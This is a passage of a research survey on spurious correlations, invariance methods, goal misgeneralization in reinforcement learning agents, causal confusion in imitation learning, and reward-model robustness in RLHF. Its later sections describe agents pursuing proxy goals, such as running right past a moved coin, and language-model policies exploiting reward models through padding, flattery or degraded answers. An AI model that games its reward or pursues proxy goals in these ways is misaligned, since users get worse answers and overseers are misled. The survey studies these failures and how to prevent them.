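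The simulation also suggests that calling a feature "causal" does little to settle this dispute. If the formula is read as a structural equation, r causes y just as x does, and r fails only because its coefficient changes. Nastl and Hardt tested whether features that experts consider causal transfer better, which is a different criterion from invariance. A learner that compared environments might have rejected place of birth and kept a feature that the target causes, provided its relationship to the target was stable. IRM's poor results on the same data are more direct evidence about invariance. However, Nastl and Hardt chose IRM's settings by validation accuracy in the training environments, and on the coloured digits this rule selects networks that rely on colour.

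### Can the benchmarks detect spurious features?

If real shifts rarely weaken spurious relations enough, a benchmark can rank a model that relies on those relations above one that doesn't. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading datasets have this problem. Their evidence is accuracy on the line, a pattern across many models in which higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy in the test environment. One would expect the opposite if models often gained training accuracy from features that reduce their test accuracy.

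The coloured digits show how the pattern arises. Colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of training cases and the digit does so in 75%. Consider models that use colour for a share t of the images and the digit for the rest. Their training accuracy is 0.75 + 0.10t. If colour is right in a share q of the test cases, their test accuracy is 0.75 + (q − 0.75)t. The two accuracies rise together whenever q is above 75%. At q = 80%, for example, models that use colour more would score higher at test, even though the relation between colour and label has changed. In the actual task q is 10%, so each percentage point of training accuracy gained by using colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points.

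Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it doesn't meet the conditions. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), their audit showed that many image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS are misspecified. They did find spurious correlations in the online comments. They recommend prioritizing datasets without accuracy on the line and looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

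Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from medical images, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after making the diagnosis. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube would not expose the model's reliance on the tube. The model would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

Many benchmarks also change something other than a correlation. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes correlation shift, as in the coloured digits, from diversity shift, where environments differ in which features appear. For example, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may be tested on sketches that have no colour or texture. Comparing how the training styles relate to the label helps little with this hard problem.

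#### Failures hidden in the averages

Across models, accuracy in the training environments can correlate positively with accuracy on a whole test set but negatively with accuracy on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to select a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy in the training environments. They measured the final correlation on models that the optimizer had not used.

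The last column of the table gives the size of the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, as a share of the test set.

| Task | Test environment | Test examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A new hospital system | 71,433 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Shifted demographic attributes | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumours on slides | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS | A new photograph collection | 2,656 | 30% |
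| Tumours on slides | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | A new camera | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%, which included more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. The selected wildlife camera pictures tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The other pictures looked more like the training pictures, with animals in the middle of the frame in daylight.

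An optimizer that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. The results also held when the optimizer and the final test used different families of network. These controls rule out chance and general difficulty, but not systematic errors in the labels. If a hospital consistently mislabels some condition, a more accurate model will disagree with the labels more often and appear to do worse.

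The subsets suggest that spurious features do more harm in existing datasets than the averages indicate. They don't show that IRM would fix this, because the models differed in architecture, starting weights and settings, but not in whether they were trained with an invariance penalty.

### Large pretrained models

Large models complicate these tests because their training data may already include the test environment. DomainBed's sketches are a new style for a network that has seen only photographs, paintings and cartoons, but not for one trained on images from across the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) warn that web-scale datasets cover so many kinds of image that a high score may no longer measure generalization to a new environment. Smaller models can have the same problem if they are pretrained on labelled images. *Rethinking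 the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and using several test environments.

In their study of hidden subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues also evaluated vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the task. The negative correlations disappeared, and accuracy on the selected subsets rose with accuracy on the original training environments, with correlations from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour slides. The researchers caution against interpreting this as robustness. Since these models did not learn the task from the original training environments, there was no reason for them to learn the spurious relations specific to those environments. They may also have seen both parts of these public datasets during pretraining.

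Models trained on broad data also rely on spurious relations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions built around spurious correlations, without limiting the test to one narrow task or one known feature. The best model answered 37.9% correctly. A broad training set may therefore remove the particular shortcuts found in older benchmarks but leave others in place. It also lacks the environment labels that IRM needs, since nobody has divided the web into environments across which the spurious relations vary.

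### What ordinary training already learns

ERM may do well on natural data because networks trained with it learn the invariant features anyway. Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier with enough spare dimensions to memorize every training example. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing an example makes the weights larger. The type of feature the classifier relies on therefore depends partly on how many examples it would still have to memorize when using each type.

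Suppose the invariant features determine the true label, the spurious feature matches it in a share γ of cases, and a share η of the training labels are wrong. A classifier that uses the invariant features has to memorize only the wrong labels, a share η. One that uses the spurious feature has to memorize a share (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη. The difference is

(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 examples, the spurious classifier has to memorize 100 more examples than the invariant one if the labels are clean, but only 50 more if a quarter of them are wrong. Label noise thus reduces the invariant classifier's advantage under ERM. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller weights overall if the spurious feature is simpler to use by enough to outweigh this difference. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in synthetic tests.

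Even a model that relies on a spurious feature may have learned the invariant ones. In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, ERM puts most of the weight on X₂. A network whose last layer did the same would fail when X₂ changed, even though its features included X₁. Refitting the last layer keeps the features and fits a new linear classifier to them on data where the spurious relation doesn't hold. If an intervention made X₂ independent of X₁ and Y, the refitted weights would be 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂.

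Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2022, and Qiao and Low cite their work as one of three papers from that year which suggest that the features learned by ERM are probably good enough. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) also supports the idea. Holding the representation fixed isolates the errors that come from the classifier, and even the most basic algorithms then generalize significantly better. The paper also found that making the representation invariant was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. More recently, Grunenwald and colleagues tested the idea with DistilBERT, though with planted features. IRM reached much higher test accuracy than ERM on the same frozen features, so those features contained information that ERM had neglected.

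Refitting needs less data than training a network but more knowledge than IRM, because someone must supply examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, such as cows on beaches. Doing this normally requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

### The criterion, the algorithms and the tests

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why invariant predictors often lose to ERM on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and a predictor restricted to those features may be weak in the benchmark's test environment. Holding out one style in PACS leaves three training environments, far below the threshold, which is to have more environments than spurious dimensions. Zhou and colleagues expect removing spurious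 features to work best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, and note that the shifts in DomainBed tend to be subtle and involve many dimensions.

The algorithms also have a weakness when the invariant features become more or less common. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) uses smoking and lung cancer as an example. Smoking may have the same effect at every hospital while the number of smokers varies. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 1% of other patients have the disease. The best predictor based on smoking then has a squared error of 0.16 for smokers and about 0.01 for the rest. Its average error is 0.085 at a hospital where half the patients smoke and 0.025 where a tenth do. Risk extrapolation (REx), a method that penalizes differences in risk between environments, would penalize this predictor even though it is invariant.

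IRM avoids this mistake with unlimited data, but Wong and colleagues show that it performs poorly on finite samples when the invariant features shift. Their method weights the patients to match the mix of smokers across environments before comparing errors. They report that it beats widely used baselines on the coloured digits and on DomainBed datasets when the invariant features shift. This is some evidence that better algorithms can improve results on existing benchmarks.

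The null results are weakest as evidence against the criterion itself. Where a spurious relation weakens only slightly, dropping the feature should reduce accuracy, so an invariant predictor that loses to ERM is consistent with the theory. The results are stronger evidence against using IRM by default, because someone with data from a few hospitals has no good evidence that it will beat ERM at the next one. They are also evidence against the assumption that features experts consider causal will be both stable and sufficient for prediction in ordinary social data.

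A fairer test would need a natural shift that reverses a relation and enough earlier environments in which that relation varied. Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital across a change in the clinical information system.

Kostin and colleagues consider how a learner can use a few labelled examples from a new environment. In their illustration, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and the new population has a different range of skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the disease changes. Nobody knows whether the other symptom's relation changes too. The two candidate predictors are therefore one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The learner can train both on the plentiful old data and use the new examples only to choose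 between them.

Let Δ be the difference in risk between the best candidate and the next best. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that about log(M)/Δ new examples are enough to match the best of M candidates, up to a constant factor, provided that there are enough old data and the inputs haven't shifted too far. With substantially fewer, no algorithm can do so reliably, even with two candidates and unlimited old data. Ordinary validation may need closer to 1/Δ² examples. If Δ is 0.05, that means on the order of 400 examples rather than 20. Large shifts tend to increase Δ, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment differs sharply from the old ones. When Δ is very small, a learner may be unable to tell two candidates apart, but choosing the wrong one then adds little risk.

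## Experiments on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent that relies on a spurious feature may keep all its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal, rather than just give wrong answers as a classifier would. Researchers have produced this failure in simple games, where they can change one thing about a level and watch what the agent does.

### The coin at the end of the level

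CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, which also ends the level. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available for training.

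Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game from screen pixels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had earned as much as going to the coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a baseline that moves and jumps to the right at random. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, which may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

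This behaviour could also mean that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues checked by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Their network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The critic had thus learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right.

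Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and larger shares improved it further. But small variations were not enough in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues started with the cheese always in the top-right corner and gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the area was quite large.

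Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned the wrong goal in an experiment that was not designed to produce this result. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which does much less damage than skilfully following a partner that is wrong.

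### Two goals under the invariance criterion

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help. To see when it could, we can treat two collections of CoinRun levels as two environments. The target is the reward, which is 1 if the agent earns it and 0 otherwise. The candidate features are "touched the coin" and "reached the right end".

Suppose first that the coin is at the right end in every level of both collections. The expected reward given either feature is then 1 in both environments. Both features are invariant and predict the reward perfectly, so no invariance test can separate them. Adding levels or environments of the same kind would not help, because environment diversity would still be zero.

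*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose an intended and an unintended goal have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) in every training situation. An agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere is then optimal throughout training, so a training process that guarantees only optimal behaviour in training may produce it. The agent will fail in any new situation where every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does badly on the intended one. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

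Suppose the coin is at the right end in 99% of the levels in one environment and 90% in the other, and we have a record of runs by an agent that always goes to the right end and never touches a moved coin by accident.

| Expected reward, given that the agent | Coin at the end in 99% of levels | Coin at the end in 90% of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right end | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Touched the coin | 1 | 1 |
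| Did not touch the coin | 0 | 0 |

Only the coin's relation to the reward is constant, so the invariance criterion selects the coin. But ordinary training on enough of these levels would favour the coin too. If the environments are equally large, predicting a reward whenever the agent reaches the right end is wrong in 5.5% of runs, while predicting it from the coin is never wrong. For classifiers, IRM had no advantage over ERM when the invariant feature was fully informative, as the coin is here. The same holds for policies, because going to the coin is best in every level, so a policy that maximizes the average reward is also optimal in each environment.

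IRMv1's invariance penalty is poorly suited to giving the few levels where the coin has been moved more influence on training. Consider a predictor that outputs 0.945, the average of 0.99 and 0.90, whenever the agent reaches the right end. Its squared error, summed over the two environments, is about 0.104, and its IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0145. If the coin is moved in only 0.1% and 0.2% of levels, the corresponding predictor has an error of about 0.003 and a penalty of about 0.000002. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of levels where the coin is moved, but the penalty shrinks with the square of the difference between the environments. For the weighted penalty to equal the error, its weight λ would have to be about 7 in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

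An invariance objective helps when the proxy predicts the training signal better than the intended feature does. This can happen if the signal is noisy or if the agent cannot observe everything that determines it. Ordinary training then selects for the proxy no matter how many levels it uses, and only a comparison between environments penalizes it.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, can teach the network to rely on a spurious feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on recordings, including new ones, because the light is always on when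 the expert brakes. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so a network that waits for the light will not brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to watch the road, and drives well.

The light is an effect of the target, like X₂ in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂. To test for the same problem in games, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, a network given this number predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with past positions predicted the expert better but covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4, though the collision count varied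 a lot between runs. Choosing the network that predicts held-out expert data better can therefore mean choosing the one that performs worse when it acts.

Comparing environments could help here. Suppose the visible road predicts braking correctly 90% of the time in every car, while the light matches braking 99% of the time in one fleet and 95% in another with older bulbs. ERM would rely mainly on the light, as it did on colour in the coloured digits, but an invariance objective could exclude it. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) follows this approach, replacing the classification error in IRM with an imitation error for each environment.

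De Haan and colleagues instead let the learner intervene. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a single network that can act while ignoring any chosen subset of the variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such subsets, each corresponding to a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions.
2. Test the hypotheses, either by letting the network act on them and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree most.

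After a few dozen episodes in two simple control tasks, the reward-based version of de Haan and colleagues' method had identified the true causes and performed almost as well as a network that wasn't given the confusing variable. It also helped in all three Atari games they tried, but the version that queries the expert did not. The method works best when each variable the network receives is either a cause or a distraction. When they mixed the variables together in one of the control tasks, the scores fell from −137 to −145 with rewards and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. If the input is a camera image, a second network has to separate the variables first.

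These trials show what happens when the light or the number on the screen no longer follows from the expert's actions, which the recordings don't show. But they require either a safe place to try out bad policies or an expert available to answer questions.

Causal confusion is still an open problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, such as driving policies that keep a stopped car stopped, policies that repeat their last action, and robot policies whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any fix works for another form. The general remedy, asking the expert for corrections while the policy runs, takes a lot of the expert's time.

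Reinforcement learning agents can create spurious correlations through their own behaviour. An agent that always takes the same corridor to a goal will see the same picture on the wall before every reward, even if the picture has nothing to do with the goal. The agent's training data therefore depend partly on its policy, whereas the environments in IRM are fixed in advance. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calls correlations created this way policy confounding, and shows that scoring actions by their advantage, as many algorithms already do, reduces it. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would normally achieve from that situation. Using it gives less weight to actions the current policy already favours, and in Suau's experiments this improved performance away from the agent's usual paths.

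### Invariance objectives for policies

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies the IRM constraint to one shared policy instead of a shared classifier. The environments must differ only in ways that don't change the best actions, such as the colour of a key.

The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each environment, and the agent acts on the average of them. It updates the policies in turn, adjusting each one to increase the average policy's reward in that environment. Under mild conditions, the points where changing any one policy alone cannot increase the average policy's reward in its environment correspond to the invariant policies.

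The table compares this method with ordinary training in environments that neither had seen.

| Task | What is new in the test | Ordinary training | Invariant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a linear system (cost, lower is better) | 1,000 irrelevant sensor readings | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Fetching a key to open a door (reward) | The key's colour | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Opening a door with a robot hook (success rate) | Much stiffer hinges | 78.2% | 81.0% |

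Only the first result is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In that task, the irrelevant readings depended on the system's state in a different way in each of the five training environments, so a policy that used them did badly when the relation changed. Even there, an ordinary policy with one extra layer achieved more than half of the improvement, reaching 64.5 without any invariance objective. In the key task, ordinary training varied so much across its ten runs that a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. In the door task, the success rates do not fully reflect a difference in technique. The invariant policy learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs, while ordinary training did so consistently in only one and otherwise relied at least partly on pushing with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff hinges.

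None of these tasks tests goal misgeneralization directly, because they contain no second goal that the agent could competently pursue. A low reward may only mean that an unfamiliar colour confused the agent. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) addresses goals more directly. It applies an invariance penalty to a reward function inferred from demonstrations, then uses that function to train new policies under altered physics.

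*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test that compares a standard agent, which receives four useful features and eight spurious ones, with a "causal" agent that does not receive the spurious ones. This comparison can measure the harm that spurious features do, but it does not test the hard part, which is identifying them, because the designer has already done that.

### Giving rare levels more weight

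In CoinRun with moved coins, the training levels contain evidence that distinguishes the two goals, but ordinary training may give it too little weight. Shah and colleagues observed this in a grid world where an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but give no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experience without monsters and went for the apples.

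Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how rare such evidence can be. In their maze with the cheese, let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals because the cheese is not in the corner, and scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training could therefore produce a policy that pursues the corner in every level. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001.

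Their solution is to train on the levels with the highest regret. A policy's regret in a level is the highest expected return any policy could achieve there minus its own expected return. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that selects for high regret will therefore choose almost only levels where the cheese is outside the corner. If the regret in each of these levels is close to 1, the average loss rises from 0.001 to nearly 1, which is large enough to affect training.

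The guarantee has a simple proof. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has an expected regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of levels it meets after training. An adversary that chose levels for low return instead of high regret could waste training on levels where regret is zero because no policy can do well, such as a maze with the cheese walled off.

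Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal reliably only when α was about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. The researchers compared this ordinary training with two existing methods that look for levels with high regret. The first stores and replays these levels, and the second also edits them to make similar ones. Both methods usually showed the agent more distinguishing levels than random drawing would, and agents trained with either one learned to find the cheese in the corner game with α at 1%. The editing method, when given exact regrets, did well at every nonzero α in all three games.

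Exact regrets are rarely available, because calculating them requires a program that can solve every level. A more practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current return. This estimate failed badly in a game where the mouse collects keys and earns reward for opening chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. The agent rarely did well in those levels by chance, so its highest return was too low and the estimated regret was too small. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

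Minimax regret is easier to use than IRM or manual data collection because it requires neither environment labels nor knowledge of the proxy goal. But it assumes that the designers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some.

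The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could choose. Including the relevant levels is easy for the mouse, since a program can put the cheese anywhere. It is harder in an example from Shah and colleagues, where an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to schedule a user's meetings with friends at restaurants, rather than wherever the user prefers. To include a case that separates these two goals, its designers would have had to imagine a pandemic. Many other features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and the set of levels, like Haavelmo's class of structures Ω, contains only the changes that someone thought to include.

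### How training history affects the goal

When the training levels do not separate two goals, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in which goal agents learn. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them in a second stage with a different object. The goal's colour and shape always occurred together within a stage, so agents could not learn from the reward whether to pursue red things or crosses.

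Brown and Young trained 298 agents in this way. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would favour in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

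Some features affected behaviour much more than others. Shapes generally had a stronger effect than colours, and the cross had the strongest effect of all. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds.

To predict preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young built a model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents. The model assigns each pair of features a similarity. The similarity K of two objects is the sum over all pairs of their features. If an agent starts without preferences and trains on goal g, the value of another object o is

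v(o) = v(g)·K(o, g)/K(g, g).

With the fitted similarities, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the goal's value and a red ring has 25%, so the agent should follow shape more than colour.

The model also explains how an early goal can block a later one. Each stage of training raises the value of its goal to the same fixed level and then stops. Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Because it already values red, a red cross starts the second stage with 42% of the required value, which leaves less training pressure to make the agent value the cross shape. After both stages, the cross shape contributes about 25% of the goal's value and red about 75%. In an agent trained only on red crosses, the shape contributes 67% and red 33%. Brown and Young saw the same effect in their agents, which learned to value a new feature much less when the new goal shared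 its other feature with the old goal.

The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs if runs in which the agent reached neither object are included, and in 79% if they are excluded. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77% and 72%. Surprisingly, a version that did not use the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history, so the ranking of features may not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in one of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, in 89% of 102 cases. Predicting which goal an agent will learn may therefore require experiments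 with similar agents on the same task.

### Agents that ask for help

When an agent cannot tell from training which goal is the right one, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to a human where these functions disagree. In CoinRun, one candidate policy would go right and another would go to the coin. They would agree in every training level and disagree in the first level where the coin has been moved. This approach can therefore work even if no training level distinguishes the goals, as long as the candidates include the intended goal.

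That condition is hard to meet. Training the same network several times from different random starting points would not be enough, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agents learned the same proxies across multiple runs. Such agents would all go right, and no disagreement would prompt them to ask. The candidates would have to be designed to differ, as in the method of de Haan and colleagues, where each one ignores a different set of variables.

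Shah and colleagues also point out that an agent that acts only when all its candidates agree may ask for help far too often, while one that averages over them depends heavily on the initial weight it gives each one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this trade-off in CoinRun with moved coins. The agent asks a mentor for help when a measure of its uncertainty is high. The experiment compares several such measures by how well the agent performs when it asks for help on a given share of time steps. It sets no fixed penalty for asking, because the importance of saving a supervisor's time relative to avoiding a mistake differs greatly between applications.

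## Evidence from reward models and language models

The reward in CoinRun came from the game's own code, so it was always correct. No program can calculate how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model learns to give a spurious feature a high score, the language model, here called the policy, can then learn to produce that feature.

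### How a reward model comes to favour length

The training data are comparisons, each with a prompt and two answers, one of which somebody preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual setup, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training minimizes −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Minimizing this loss gives weight to any feature that helps predict the choice. If people in the data chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer answer gets a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Bullet points and flattery also get a bonus if they are more common in the preferred answers. These bonuses make the reward model more accurate on new comparisons from the same source. But a policy trained on these scores can raise its score by padding every answer, whether or not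 the padding helps the reader.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy can exploit a reward model in mathematics, where the final answer can be checked independently. They trained policies with four reward models, including two earlier attempts at better ones, GoalRM and InfoRM, and their own, CausalRM. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better of two solutions and how often the resulting policy got the right answer. "Familiar" problems come from the same sources as the training data.

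| Reward model | Comparisons, familiar | Comparisons, new | Policy, familiar | Policy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was almost as accurate on comparisons as the standard reward model, yet training on its scores made the policy much worse than when it started. During training, InfoRM's scores diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when a policy is trained to maximize a reward model's scores.

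If people do like flattery, it may be a stable cause of their choices, and a method that keeps every stable cause would keep it. Only the designer's intention rules flattery out, just as it rules out using an angler's hands to recognize a tench in a picture. A remedy therefore needs a source of information about that intention.

### Crome: a language model names the causes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to identify the relevant features. Its method, Crome, assumes that an answer's quality depends only on a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance. It also assumes that this relation would stay the same with different annotators or a different source of answers, while relations involving length or format might not. Crome does not test this stability by comparing environments, as ICP and IRM do.

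The method has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original comparisons.

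When two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither addresses it, so they are equally useless and treated as a tie. Any difference in their scores must come from something else, such as length. The loss for a tie is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. This penalizes reliance on spurious features without anyone having to list them or edit an answer's style.

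However, the ties teach the reward model to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. A reward model that gave a length bonus only to relevant answers would satisfy every tie, much like the predictor that is invariant only near its training data. The rewritten pairs may not rule this out, because a clearer or more complete answer is often longer too. The ties also miss some kinds of flattery. An answer that agrees with an opinion in the user's question no longer agrees with anything once the question changes, so the tie does not train the reward model to ignore agreement.

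Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to reduce reliance on features unrelated to the question. They tested all three on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in four categories. These are the results for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that judge two answers side by side.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
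|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

They repeated the comparison with three base models and two types of reward model. Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six cases, but did worse on chat in five and on hard chat in three. Safety and reasoning depend on whether an answer is harmful or correct, so part of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of harm and correctness rather than from ignoring style. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini, Crome averaged 85.2%, still ahead of RRM, but Gemma-3-27B is still much larger than the reward model it helped train.

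A second test, reWordBench, is closer to a test of invariance because it alters RewardBench's comparisons in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of the 23. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Both reward models were still quite sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, and most of Crome's lead on the altered comparisons came from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

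Another version of Crome, which did better on reWordBench, rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content while keeping its original style, then labels the two answers a tie. This targets style more directly, but the rewriting is imperfect, and the version with unrelated questions did better on RewardBench.

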